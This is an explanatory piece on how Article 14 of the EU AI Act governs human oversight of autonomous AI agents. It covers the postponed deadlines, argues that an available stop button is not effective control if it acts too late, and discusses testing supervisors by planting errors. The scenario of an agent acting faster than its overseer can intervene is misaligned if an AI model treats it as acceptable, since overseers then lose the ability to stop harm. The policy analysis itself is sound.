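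The wording of Article 14 has not changed since 2024, but it will apply later than planned. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), adopted in July, postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. One reason it gives is that the technical standards were late. Systems already on the market by those dates are generally exempt unless their design later changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. An agent that gets a new model every few months may not stay exempt for long.

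Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not require a person to approve each step. Oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The article does require human confirmation for certain biometric identification systems, where two people must normally verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. This suggests that the lawmakers spelled out such a requirement where they wanted one. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law*, the Act's definition of an AI system covers both agents that need confirmation for every action and agents that carry out many steps alone.

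It is less clear whether a fast agent can comply. *Regulating AI Agents* concludes that the Act's approach to oversight appears ill-suited to systems meant to work largely without people. It argues that the Act assumes a system's risks stay fairly stable after release, while an agent adapts as it works. *AI Agents Under EU Law* concludes that high-risk agents cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if their behaviour drifts in ways that nobody can trace. This doesn't rule out a fast agent whose changes are recorded. The paper advises providers to start with a complete inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows and connected systems, and of the people it affects.

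Speed still matters because of the word "effectively". The shop owner's stop button works, but the stop arrives 30 seconds too late to prevent the harm. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, call it an error to treat an available takeover button as proof of effective control. On that reading, a provider would need a hold, a veto window or a standing rule for any high-risk action that happens faster than its supervisor can respond. Courts have not settled the question, since the article does not apply until December 2027.

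Article 9 of the Act also requires providers to test a high-risk system before release against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" they set in advance, and to review its risks regularly throughout its life. The Act doesn't specify how to test the people who oversee the system. A provider could reasonably plant errors for supervisors to catch and set a threshold, for example 95% confidence that they miss fewer than one in ten.
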